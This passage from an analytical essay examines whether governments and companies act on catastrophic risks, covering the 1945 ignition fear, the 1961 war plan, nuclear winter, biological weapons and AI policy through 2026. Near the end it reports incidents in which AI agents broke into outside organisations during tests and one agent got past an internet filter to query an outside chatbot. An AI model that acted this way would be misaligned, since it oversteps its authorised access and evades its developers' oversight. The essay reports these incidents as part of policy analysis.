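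Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who later wrote about the episode, told The Real News Network that no scientist came forward to warn of the danger to life on Earth. There is no known record of anyone telling President Roosevelt or President Truman about it. After the war, Bethe assured a Senate committee that igniting the air or sea seemed "extremely unlikely", Time reported.

Hitler may have known more than Roosevelt about the risk of igniting the atmosphere. In another interview with The Real News Network, Ellsberg said that Albert Speer told Hitler in 1942 that an atomic bomb was possible and that Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, had mentioned this risk. Hitler apparently disliked the idea that life on Earth might end under his rule. This story comes from Speer, who is not a reliable witness about himself or Hitler. It also doesn't show that fear of extinction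 stopped the German project, because Speer had explained that a bomb would take longer than Hitler expected the war to last.

The first test is poor evidence of what governments will accept, because a few physicists judged the risk and the president who could have stopped them probably never heard of it. The hydrogen bomb is a better case. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, a committee of scientists chaired by Oppenheimer advised the American government against a crash programme to build one. Fermi and Isidor Rabi added that a weapon with no limit to its power was a danger to all of humanity and "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light".

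The Atomic Energy Commission passed this advice on to Truman, who made his decision on 31 January 1950 in a meeting of about seven minutes. Officials who were there said he asked whether the Russians could build the weapon, was told that they could, and said that the United States had no choice. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity. If Sakharov was right, Truman's restraint would not have stopped the Soviet programme. But Truman could not have known this, and he didn't try to find out by proposing a joint ban, as Fermi and Rabi had suggested.

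### What the 1961 war plan would have done

By 1961 the United States had a single plan for general nuclear war. In *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts*, Ellsberg (2009) describes drafting a question that the White House sent to the Joint Chiefs of Staff in President Kennedy's name. It asked how many people the plan would kill in the Soviet Union and China. He told Democracy Now! that he had expected the question to embarrass the Joint Chiefs, because planners had exact figures for targets and aircraft but, as far as he knew, none for victims. They answered within about a week, and he then asked how many people the plan would kill in the rest of the world.

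| Where people would die | Estimated deaths from American attacks |
|---|---|
| Soviet Union and China | 275 million within hours, 325 million within six months |
| Eastern Europe | About 100 million |
| Western Europe (American allies) | Up to 100 million from fallout, depending on the wind |
| Mostly neutral neighbours, such as Finland, Austria and India | At least 100 million from fallout |
| United States | No estimate given |

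The total was roughly 600 million, or about a fifth of the people then alive. It left out deaths from Soviet retaliation and from fire, which American planners ignored because they found its effects harder to predict than those of blast. Ellsberg thinks including fire would have at least doubled the number killed directly.

These figures rest on his memory. The historian Burr (2023) notes that the document is still missing, though it may be among Pentagon papers that archivists haven't yet processed. A separate 1961 report by the Joint Chiefs, on a possible war over Berlin, estimated that a full attack would kill 212 million people, including about 108 million Soviet citizens, half the country's population. This total should probably be compared with the 325 million in the first row of the table, not with the worldwide total, and it is about a third lower. The exact number hardly affects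 the question of whether the government knew it was planning for hundreds of millions of deaths.

Other studies estimated American deaths. In 1958 a secret committee predicted that a Soviet attack with 553 weapons would kill 50 million of 179 million Americans, and that the American reply would kill 196 million people in the Soviet bloc and China within a month. The committee still concluded that the "balance of strength" would favour the United States. According to the Center for Public Integrity, officials briefed President Eisenhower on a forecast of this kind in 1958, and the government kept it secret for more than half a century.

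American leaders took American deaths into account when they chose their weapons. In 1962 Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, advised Kennedy against an air force proposal to build weapons that could destroy the Soviet arsenal in a first strike. He said the Soviet missiles that survived could still kill about 50 million Americans, which was not "acceptable". Kennedy agreed. By contrast, fallout on allies and neutral countries seems to have had little influence on the 1961 war plan. The plan called for attacks on every large Chinese city even if China was not involved in the war, and Ellsberg says Eisenhower insisted on a single plan largely to save money.

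Eisenhower had also secretly authorised regional commanders to use nuclear weapons if they lost contact with Washington in a crisis. Ellsberg learned that the commander in the Pacific had passed this authority to subordinates, and that communications with Washington failed about once a day. The arrangement was meant to guarantee retaliation if the president died, but it meant a war could more easily start by mistake.

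Eisenhower was reportedly appalled by the plan he approved. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, recalled Kennedy remarking after a briefing on nuclear war, "And we call ourselves the human race." Both presidents aimed to prevent war by making it unbearable, and if deterrence worked, nobody would die. They knowingly accepted some risk of national destruction and of a great many deaths in countries that had no say. But in 1961 nobody had told them that a nuclear war might threaten people everywhere.

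### Nuclear winter

That warning came in the 1980s. A nuclear attack on cities would start enormous fires, and their smoke would contain soot. The soot would absorb sunlight and heat the air around it, making the sooty air rise, possibly into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash the soot out. It could then spread around the world and stay there for years. The ground below would be darker, colder and drier, and crops would fail even in countries that had not been bombed.

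In December 1983 Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the first detailed estimate of how nuclear war would affect the climate, in *Science*. They calculated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosions could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 degrees Celsius, and that a much smaller attack on cities, of about 100 megatons, could also have severe effects. Biologists writing in the same issue said they could not exclude human extinction.

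The first model of nuclear winter treated the planet as if it were all land and had no winds or seasons. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported that a model with oceans, which hold a great deal of heat, showed much milder cooling. They thought the chance of a global apocalypse was now vanishingly small, though they still expected serious harm to food supplies. In 1991 Sagan warned that burning oil wells in Kuwait might disrupt the climate across much of Asia, but most of the smoke stayed low and soon fell out of the air.

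The severe forecasts returned in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate the smoke over ten years. In their simulation, 150 million tonnes of soot from a war between the United States and Russia cooled the world by 7 or 8 degrees on average. The smoke also rose higher and stayed up longer than earlier models had suggested. A 2022 study in *Nature Food* estimated the effect on harvests and concluded that more than 5 billion people could starve within two years. Burr cites this figure alongside the much smaller official estimates, which cover only the direct effects of explosions and sometimes fallout.

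Scientists now disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. That depends on how much fuel a city contains, how much of it burns, how much of the smoke is soot, and how much of the soot rises high enough. If each of the four quantities were half what the severe forecasts assume, the 150 million tonnes would fall to about 9 million. A 2018 study at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a regional war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise to cause a nuclear winter. Robock and his colleagues replied that the simulated area contained too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too early.

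*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*, a 2025 review written for Congress by a committee of the US National Academies, found large uncertainties at every stage, from the fires to the effects on food. It recommended that research groups run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on the subject, due to report in 2027. Britain, France and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against creating it.

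### Did the warning change policy?

Political leaders soon heard about nuclear winter. President Reagan mentioned it in an interview in 1985. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The world's nuclear arsenals peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and have since fallen to around 12,000.

The timing fits, but the Cold War was also ending, the Soviet economy was failing, and both governments had far more weapons than they could use. Gorbachev's statement is the best evidence that the warning mattered, though he made it long afterwards, when it reflected well on him. In 1985 the American Defense Department told Congress that nuclear winter was possible and that this possibility strengthened the case for the government's existing policies, including its missile defence programme.

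The size of the remaining arsenals is better evidence. Sagan and Turco argued that a few hundred warheads would be enough to deter an attack and much less likely to cause a nuclear winter. If governments had reduced their arsenals mainly to avoid a nuclear winter, we would expect the United States and Russia to have cut theirs to about that level, but each still has several thousand warheads.

The plans changed slowly too, and mostly for other reasons. Burr reports that huge casualty estimates led President Nixon to seek smaller options, which he ordered in 1974, nine years before the *Science* article. Presidents Carter and Reagan also told planners to reduce civilian deaths. But the smaller options still required large numbers of weapons, and the White House and Pentagon did not get planners to produce less destructive ones until the late 1980s. Planners' work since then is secret. They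 had also long left fire, the source of the smoke, out of their estimates.

If the severe forecasts of nuclear winter are right, a country that launched a large attack could starve its own people even if the enemy never fired back. In earlier models of deterrence, the danger of attacking comes from the enemy's reply, which an attacker might hope to prevent by striking first. A government that believed these forecasts would have a selfish reason to rule out large attacks on cities, yet neither Washington nor Moscow has publicly cited nuclear winter as a reason to rule them out.

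### Biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks, without waiting for any Soviet agreement. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. A few months later he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce.

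The danger Nixon named was real, but his advisers also told him that he was giving up little. Germs take days to act, depend on the weather, and could infect the army that used them. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson argued that developing biological weapons would mainly help poorer countries, by showing them a cheap way to kill on a large scale. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire remembered him saying in private that he would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

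Officials disagreed about the military value of biological weapons, however. In secret trials over the Pacific in the 1960s, American aircraft had infected animals across large areas of sea, and the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the weapons. Public anger also influenced the decision, after thousands of sheep died near an army testing ground for chemical weapons in Utah in 1968. The decision shows a government renouncing a dangerous weapon without a treaty or inspections, but most of the president's civilian advisers thought he could do without that weapon.

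In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but provided for no inspections. It then expanded its own programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise and employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its directors, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

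If biological weapons were useless to a nuclear power, the Soviet Union should have given them up too. Some Soviet officials said they never believed that the Americans had stopped. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence encouraged this suspicion by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, also describe how the biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership to pay for modern genetic research by promising new weapons. That seems to fit Allison's account of competing officials better than the idea of a government weighing threats to its survival.

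The weapons included smallpox, which spreads from person to person. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, said the military kept 20 tonnes of it, an amount outsiders haven't been able to confirm. By the 1980s the disease no longer existed in nature and countries had stopped vaccinating against it, so an attack could have started an epidemic that eventually reached the Soviet Union. Like Perimeter, the programme could not deter anyone while it was secret.

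### Sears on nations and humanity

Nathan Sears, who saw the persistence of such threats as a challenge to realism, set out his explanation in his 2023 doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. Scholars of security say that leaders "securitise" an issue when they persuade others that it threatens survival and justifies emergency measures. "Macrosecuritization" means doing this on behalf of all humanity. Sears argued that when great powers are rivals, their leaders are more likely to present a technology as a matter of national security, so that getting it before the enemy does takes priority over the danger to everyone.

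His leading example of failure is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control after 1945. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work. The Americans would destroy their bombs once the controls were operating. The Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterwards. Each side asked the other to take the first risk, and Fearon's commitment problem explains why neither would. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

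Sears also counted early efforts to deal with global warming as a failure. He counted the ban on biological weapons and the 1987 agreement to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals as successes. Calling the biological weapons ban a success is generous, because one of the two main powers was secretly breaking it from the start. If success means removing the danger, not just signing a treaty, the ban was at least partly a failure.

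Rivalry also can't be the whole explanation. The United States and the Soviet Union were still rivals in 1972 and 1987, when they joined the two agreements that Sears counted as successes. The military value of what governments were asked to give up distinguishes his successes from his failures about as well as rivalry does. Ozone-destroying chemicals gave neither side a military advantage, and manufacturers were developing substitutes. Most American officials thought biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal. Atomic bombs seemed indispensable to both governments. Rivalry probably matters most when the dangerous thing is also a source of power, but with so few cases it is hard to separate the effects of rivalry from those of military value.

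Katzke and Futerman reply to Sears that a state may rationally put a more likely threat to itself ahead of a risk to all of humanity. Their argument fits the hydrogen bomb and the Baruch Plan well, because in both cases each government feared that its rival would have a weapon that it lacked.

This explanation fits the later cases less well. Reducing an arsenal from 30,000 warheads to a few hundred might leave a country exposed if its rival cheated, but nobody has shown that several thousand are needed to prevent that, and the extra weapons increase the danger to the country that owns them. It is even harder to identify a likelier threat that the Soviet Union averted by secretly stockpiling smallpox. The Soviet government may have believed there was one, but the history of Biopreparat suggests that ambitious scientists and a secretive military did much to persuade it.

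## Do governments recognise the danger from AI, and how have they acted?

Today's leaders have heard the warnings about AI, whereas Roosevelt and Truman probably never heard that an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers, along with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But leaders who have heard such warnings may not believe them, or may believe them and still not act.

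### Why leaders may not believe the warnings

Experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and how quickly it will advance. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster on the scale of human extinction. The rest thought the risk was lower. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer work by 2027, while Sarah Kreps expects AGI to take 15 to 30 years. The editors let each contributor define AGI, so the two may be forecasting different things. Given this range of views, officials who would rather not act can easily find a well-qualified expert who sees no hurry.

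The people who know most about the most capable AI systems usually work for the companies that sell them. Officials have reason to discount what they say, including their warnings, because calling a product dangerously powerful also advertises it. Suppose an official thinks there is a 5 percent chance that superintelligence would escape control, and then hears a chief executive warn that it would. If the official believes executives would say this 90 percent of the time if it were true and 60 percent of the time if it were false, the estimate should rise only to about 7 percent. The same warning from a scientist with nothing to sell, who would also give it 90 percent of the time if it were true but only 10 percent of the time if it were false, should raise the estimate to about 32 percent. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists to give this warning, don't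 run AI companies, so distrust of the industry is a poor reason to dismiss it.

There has also never been an AI catastrophe, so officials have no past example to look at. Some earlier alarms look false in hindsight. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, then released it nine months later without obvious harm. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the risks of technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Companies have since released many such systems. An official who remembers only the alarm may conclude that the signatories were wrong, though they weren't predicting that the next model would kill everyone. The years since then without a catastrophe are weak evidence about superintelligence, because nobody has built it yet.

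Leaders also have a motive to doubt the warning. A president who accepted it might have to confront some of the country's largest companies, give up economic growth and military power, and explain to voters why China might get ahead. People tend to demand more evidence for conclusions they dislike, and they may not notice that they do. For example, a minister might accept every reassuring report but send each alarming one to another expert for a second opinion. If experts are evenly split, only a quarter of the reports will still be alarming after that. The minister will think that most experts see little danger, even though nobody has lied.

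Each group may also assume another group is dealing with the problem. *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes policymakers in Washington who thought the companies had their systems under control, and people in the industry who thought regulation would solve the problem. An adviser told Yudkowsky and Soares that, as of June 2025, Congress generally didn't believe the companies when they said they were working on superintelligence. Politicians who talked about winning the race may therefore have meant a race to build better chatbots. These are the impressions of two campaigners, and much has happened since 2025. But they suggest how a country could neglect a danger that many of its leaders would call serious.

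### Would understanding be enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares think leaders who expected AI to kill them and their children would sincerely keep to a treaty. Max Tegmark, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, thinks such leaders would stop its development even without one. He argues that neither the American government nor the Chinese Communist Party has any interest in letting a domestic company build a machine that would take power from it. Each would therefore forbid uncontrollable AGI at home for its own sake, and the two would then want to stop everyone else from building it. He blames their failure to do so on disinformation, which he compares to the campaigns that defended tobacco, asbestos and leaded petrol.

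Other people think competition would produce the same behaviour whatever leaders believed. A company that takes time to make its systems safe may lose customers and investors to one that doesn't, and a careful state may lose ground to a reckless one. Careful companies and states either drop out or become less careful, and eventually someone builds a deadly system, even though nobody wanted that outcome.

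One reply is that competition doesn't usually make people do what they know to be suicidal. Chief executives don't poison their staff to raise the share price. But poisoning staff wouldn't help a company compete, whereas developing AI faster does, right up to the disaster. Both sides accept that most people in the race don't see it as suicide, but they disagree about whether those people would stop if they did.

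The answer depends on how certain leaders became. In the build-or-pause model, a state gains (1 − *p*) × *W* by joining a race its rival has already started, where *p* is the risk of catastrophe and *W* is the value of winning. If *W* is 100, joining is worth 90 when the risk is 10 percent, but only 1 when it is 99 percent, and then the cost of the data centres might deter a government. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be right about leaders who shared their near-certainty. Leaders who shared the median expert's view would also have understood the warning, but could still race.

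### Will humanity rally?

Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, was more hopeful on a podcast in June 2025. He suggested that "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI destroys humanity or civilisation, is "self-modulating" (PPC Land, 2025). He thinks people tend to cooperate when they face a threat, so the higher the risk becomes, the more likely they are to act on it.

Windows Central left out some words when it quoted Sundar Pichai as saying that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". In Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sundar Pichai*, he says his optimism "doesn’t mean I think the underlying risk is actually pretty high", which, taken literally, is almost the opposite. He may have misspoken, since he went on to express faith in humanity "rising up to meet that moment", which makes more sense if he thinks the danger is serious. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the shortened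 quote, so their charge that he is building something he considers very dangerous is weaker than it looks.

His argument doesn't depend on the figure. We can see what the argument implies with a simple model in which the chance that people rally equals the risk they perceive, and rallying always works.

| Risk if nobody rallies | Remaining risk if people perceive it accurately | Remaining risk if they perceive half of it |
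|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 percent | 9.5 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 percent | 37.5 percent |
| 90 percent | 9 percent | 49.5 percent |

If people perceive the risk accurately, the mechanism in Pichai's argument works well against a very obvious danger but does almost nothing about a 10 percent risk. If they underestimate the risk by half, it fails worst when the danger is greatest. The argument therefore depends on people recognising the danger, and the reasons for disbelief make that doubtful.

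People also have to act together in time. Governments agreed to phase out ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. That damage was visible while there was still time to limit it, but a superintelligence that hid its aims might give no such warning.

Yudkowsky and Soares object that Pichai is racing to build the technology while hoping that humanity will deal with the risks he is helping to create. Companies, voters and ministers also have less reason to act if each expects somebody else to step in.

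### What Washington and Beijing said before 2026

A government that mentions a danger shows that it is aware of the danger. If it also states a probability, outsiders can judge whether its policy fits its beliefs. Action that requires a government to give something up is better evidence than either, because statements are easy to make. For example, a government that intended to race might praise caution in the hope that its rivals would slow down.

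In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They warned that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether intentional or not. They gave no probability and promised no limits on development, so the declaration shows only that they were aware of the danger. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share the results of safety tests with the American government, which placed a small burden on companies. President Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

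At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance said nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety". He was less dismissive in May, when Ross Douthat of the New York Times asked him whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too, which could leave Americans enslaved to Chinese AI. He also said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which an AI race can end with machines killing everyone.

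Vance was clearly aware of the danger, although he gave no estimate of its size. His answer is close to the race argument, since he took the possibility of losing control seriously and still doubted that his country could safely stop. But he didn't say that the United States would race whatever happened. A government in his position might pause if it could verify that China had paused too.

Chinese statements have referred to human control more often. In October 2023 Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for AI to remain under human control. In November 2024 he and Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. He returned to the subject at the White House in September 2026, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). When he met Trump in Shenzhen that November, he urged the two countries to "ensure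 that AI remains under human control", according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

Repeating this for three years suggests a settled policy, but Xi's meaning is less clear. "Human control" could refer to a superintelligence that nobody can switch off, to weapons, or to the Communist Party's control over what chatbots say. Since 2023 China has required companies to assess the security of public chatbots, and much of that work concerns forbidden content. Xi also gives up little by making these appeals. If China is behind in the AI race, it gains when the United States slows down, whether or not Chinese leaders fear extinction.

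### The accord and the dialogue of 2026

American statements became harder to interpret in September 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump had signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Officials who use the new term may mean a chatbot, a military drone or any other kind of AI, so their use of it is not evidence that they are thinking about a system far beyond human ability.

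On 29 September, the day of that order, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI signed an accord with Trump at the White House. Three days earlier, Trump had said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

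The government followed up in October, when Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force began work with a 120-day timetable and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

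On 3 December, members of the force met the six companies and set dates for some of the promises. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by the end of the year. They are also to announce by then how they will monitor the alignment of their models and keep them from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". They committed to minimum standards for these controls by the end of January 2027.

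An AI system that breaks into computers against its developers' wishes is a limited but real case of losing control, so the government is addressing part of the danger. Keeping the promises also requires some money and staff time from the companies. But the published milestones don't require a company to stop training a model that fails its checks, and they don't set a maximum acceptable level of risk. A government could make the same demands of an industry it considered no more dangerous than banking.

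China's commerce ministry said the United States and China held their first talks on AI during trade consultations in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to continue the talks, with the next exchange due by November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that, by the American account, they also agreed on the term "super intelligence".

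Bessent said on 10 November that the talks should guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could build some of the trust that a stag hunt requires. The incident channel could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI system for a deliberate attack, but neither measure would show whether the other side was secretly racing.

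Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, so the planned exchange took place at least at the highest level. Published accounts mention no separate session for specialists and no exchange of testing methods. In its account, China promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions that AI makes. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, that agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks.

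Trump sounded more worried than he had in September. He told reporters on 20 November that the problem with superintelligence was that "it may be too super", and that he and Xi would therefore create "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what these would be or when the two countries would negotiate them. He had other reasons to want to appear careful. Voters in that month's midterm elections had shown that they opposed unlimited building of data centres, and growing technical outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

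He has also said he opposes "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which he calls "almost completely good". He may still recognise some danger, since his remarks are consistent with the view that AI has some serious risks and that slowing down would be worse.

Washington's most expensive decision that week was meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the administration issued a rule that increased scrutiny of chip exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips. Such limits cost American companies sales, and China threatened countermeasures. Trump also said he would keep pushing for data centres in the United States and penalise companies that tried to build them abroad.

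Export controls could make everyone safer if they gave the United States a long enough lead to slow down and work on ways to control AI, as Aschenbrenner hoped. Trump's refusal to slow AI development counts against interpreting the controls this way. The United States has so far spent more on winning the race than on making it safer, as the race argument predicts.

### Companies that warn and continue

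The people who run AI companies have been much franker than governments. In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. Fortune (2026) reports that Lila Ibrahim, an executive at Google DeepMind, wouldn't give a percentage but said the odds of extinction were not zero. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer and a co-author of the proposal to deter AI projects by sabotage, wrote that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. All three companies have kept building more capable systems. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and launched xAI a few months later.

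These people have heard the arguments, and many repeat them in public. If understanding the danger were enough to make people stop, we would expect them to stop first. They may not believe what they say, or they may believe it but expect others to build the technology anyway, and think their own company would be more careful. The second explanation fits Amodei's figure better. According to the break-even formula, someone facing a 25 percent risk should build against a rival that has paused only if the catastrophe is less than three times as bad as success is good. If the rival is already racing, the same person could think the catastrophe is a thousand times as bad as success is good and still join in.

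Anthropic made this reasoning explicit in February 2026, when it rewrote its safety policy. It had earlier pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an article in Semafor, reports that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over a competitor.

Yudkowsky and Soares could fairly reply that a 25 percent risk is very different from the near-certainty they have in mind. But that reply makes their claim hard to test, because hardly anyone in a position to build superintelligence is as certain as they are.

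Some companies did pause parts of their training in 2026, after their AI systems had actually misbehaved. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, when hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It wrote in *Path to Astra*, published in September, that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after finding that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

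On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company responded by pausing all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. It also shelved a model release planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests.

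These pauses cost money and delayed work, and OpenAI didn't wait for all its rivals to pause too. Anthropic released a new model two days after the September incident, and Google announced one the following week. In the simplest models of a race, a company shouldn't pause while its competitors continue. The pauses are therefore good evidence that the people in charge can change their conduct when they recognise a danger.

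These pauses are weaker evidence about extinction, because they don't show that the companies would stop for years over a forecast. The companies were responding to break-ins that had already happened, for which they might face lawsuits, investigations and angry customers, and a pause of a few weeks is unlikely to decide a race. Within a week of restarting its largest training run, OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a model it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk. Kennedy became more willing to bargain after a pilot had died over Cuba, and these companies likewise became more careful after harm had occurred.

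### Is perceived risk rising?

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful. In their model, this makes a joint pause more likely. They point to the two public statements of 2023, Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration, and the network of AI safety institutes that eleven countries and the European Union agreed to form in 2024. In a 2023 poll they cite, 43 percent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. In a 2025 poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable.

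The polls asked different questions, so they can't show that concern has risen. Most of the government actions on the list date from 2023 and 2024, and several were later reversed. Trump revoked Biden's order, and in 2025 both the British and American institutes dropped "safety" from their names. Two of the paper's seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 poll. This doesn't make the evidence false, but it is a reason to look for evidence from other sources.

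In November 2026, a president who had rejected brakes on AI in September promised guardrails. By then, six companies had accepted deadlines for outside audits, and the two leading powers had agreed to report incidents to each other. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Awareness of the danger has probably grown since Roussel and colleagues finished their paper in spring 2026, but that summer's incidents seem to have contributed more than the expert warnings the paper emphasises.

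Greater awareness may not change a government's choice, because that choice depends on how likely the government thinks a catastrophe is. Roussel and colleagues' thresholds for two equal states assume a 15 percent risk, and other estimates change them greatly, even if the head start from cutting corners stays the same. The table shows how large the harm from a catastrophe must be, as a multiple of the benefit of victory, before a state should pause.

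| Perceived risk | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| 15 percent | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 percent | 0.3 | 3.1 |

If a government thought a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, and put the risk at 15 percent, it would pause whatever its rival did. If it put the risk at 5 percent, it would pause only if it trusted its rival to pause too. None of the American or Chinese statements described here gives a probability, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies to either government.
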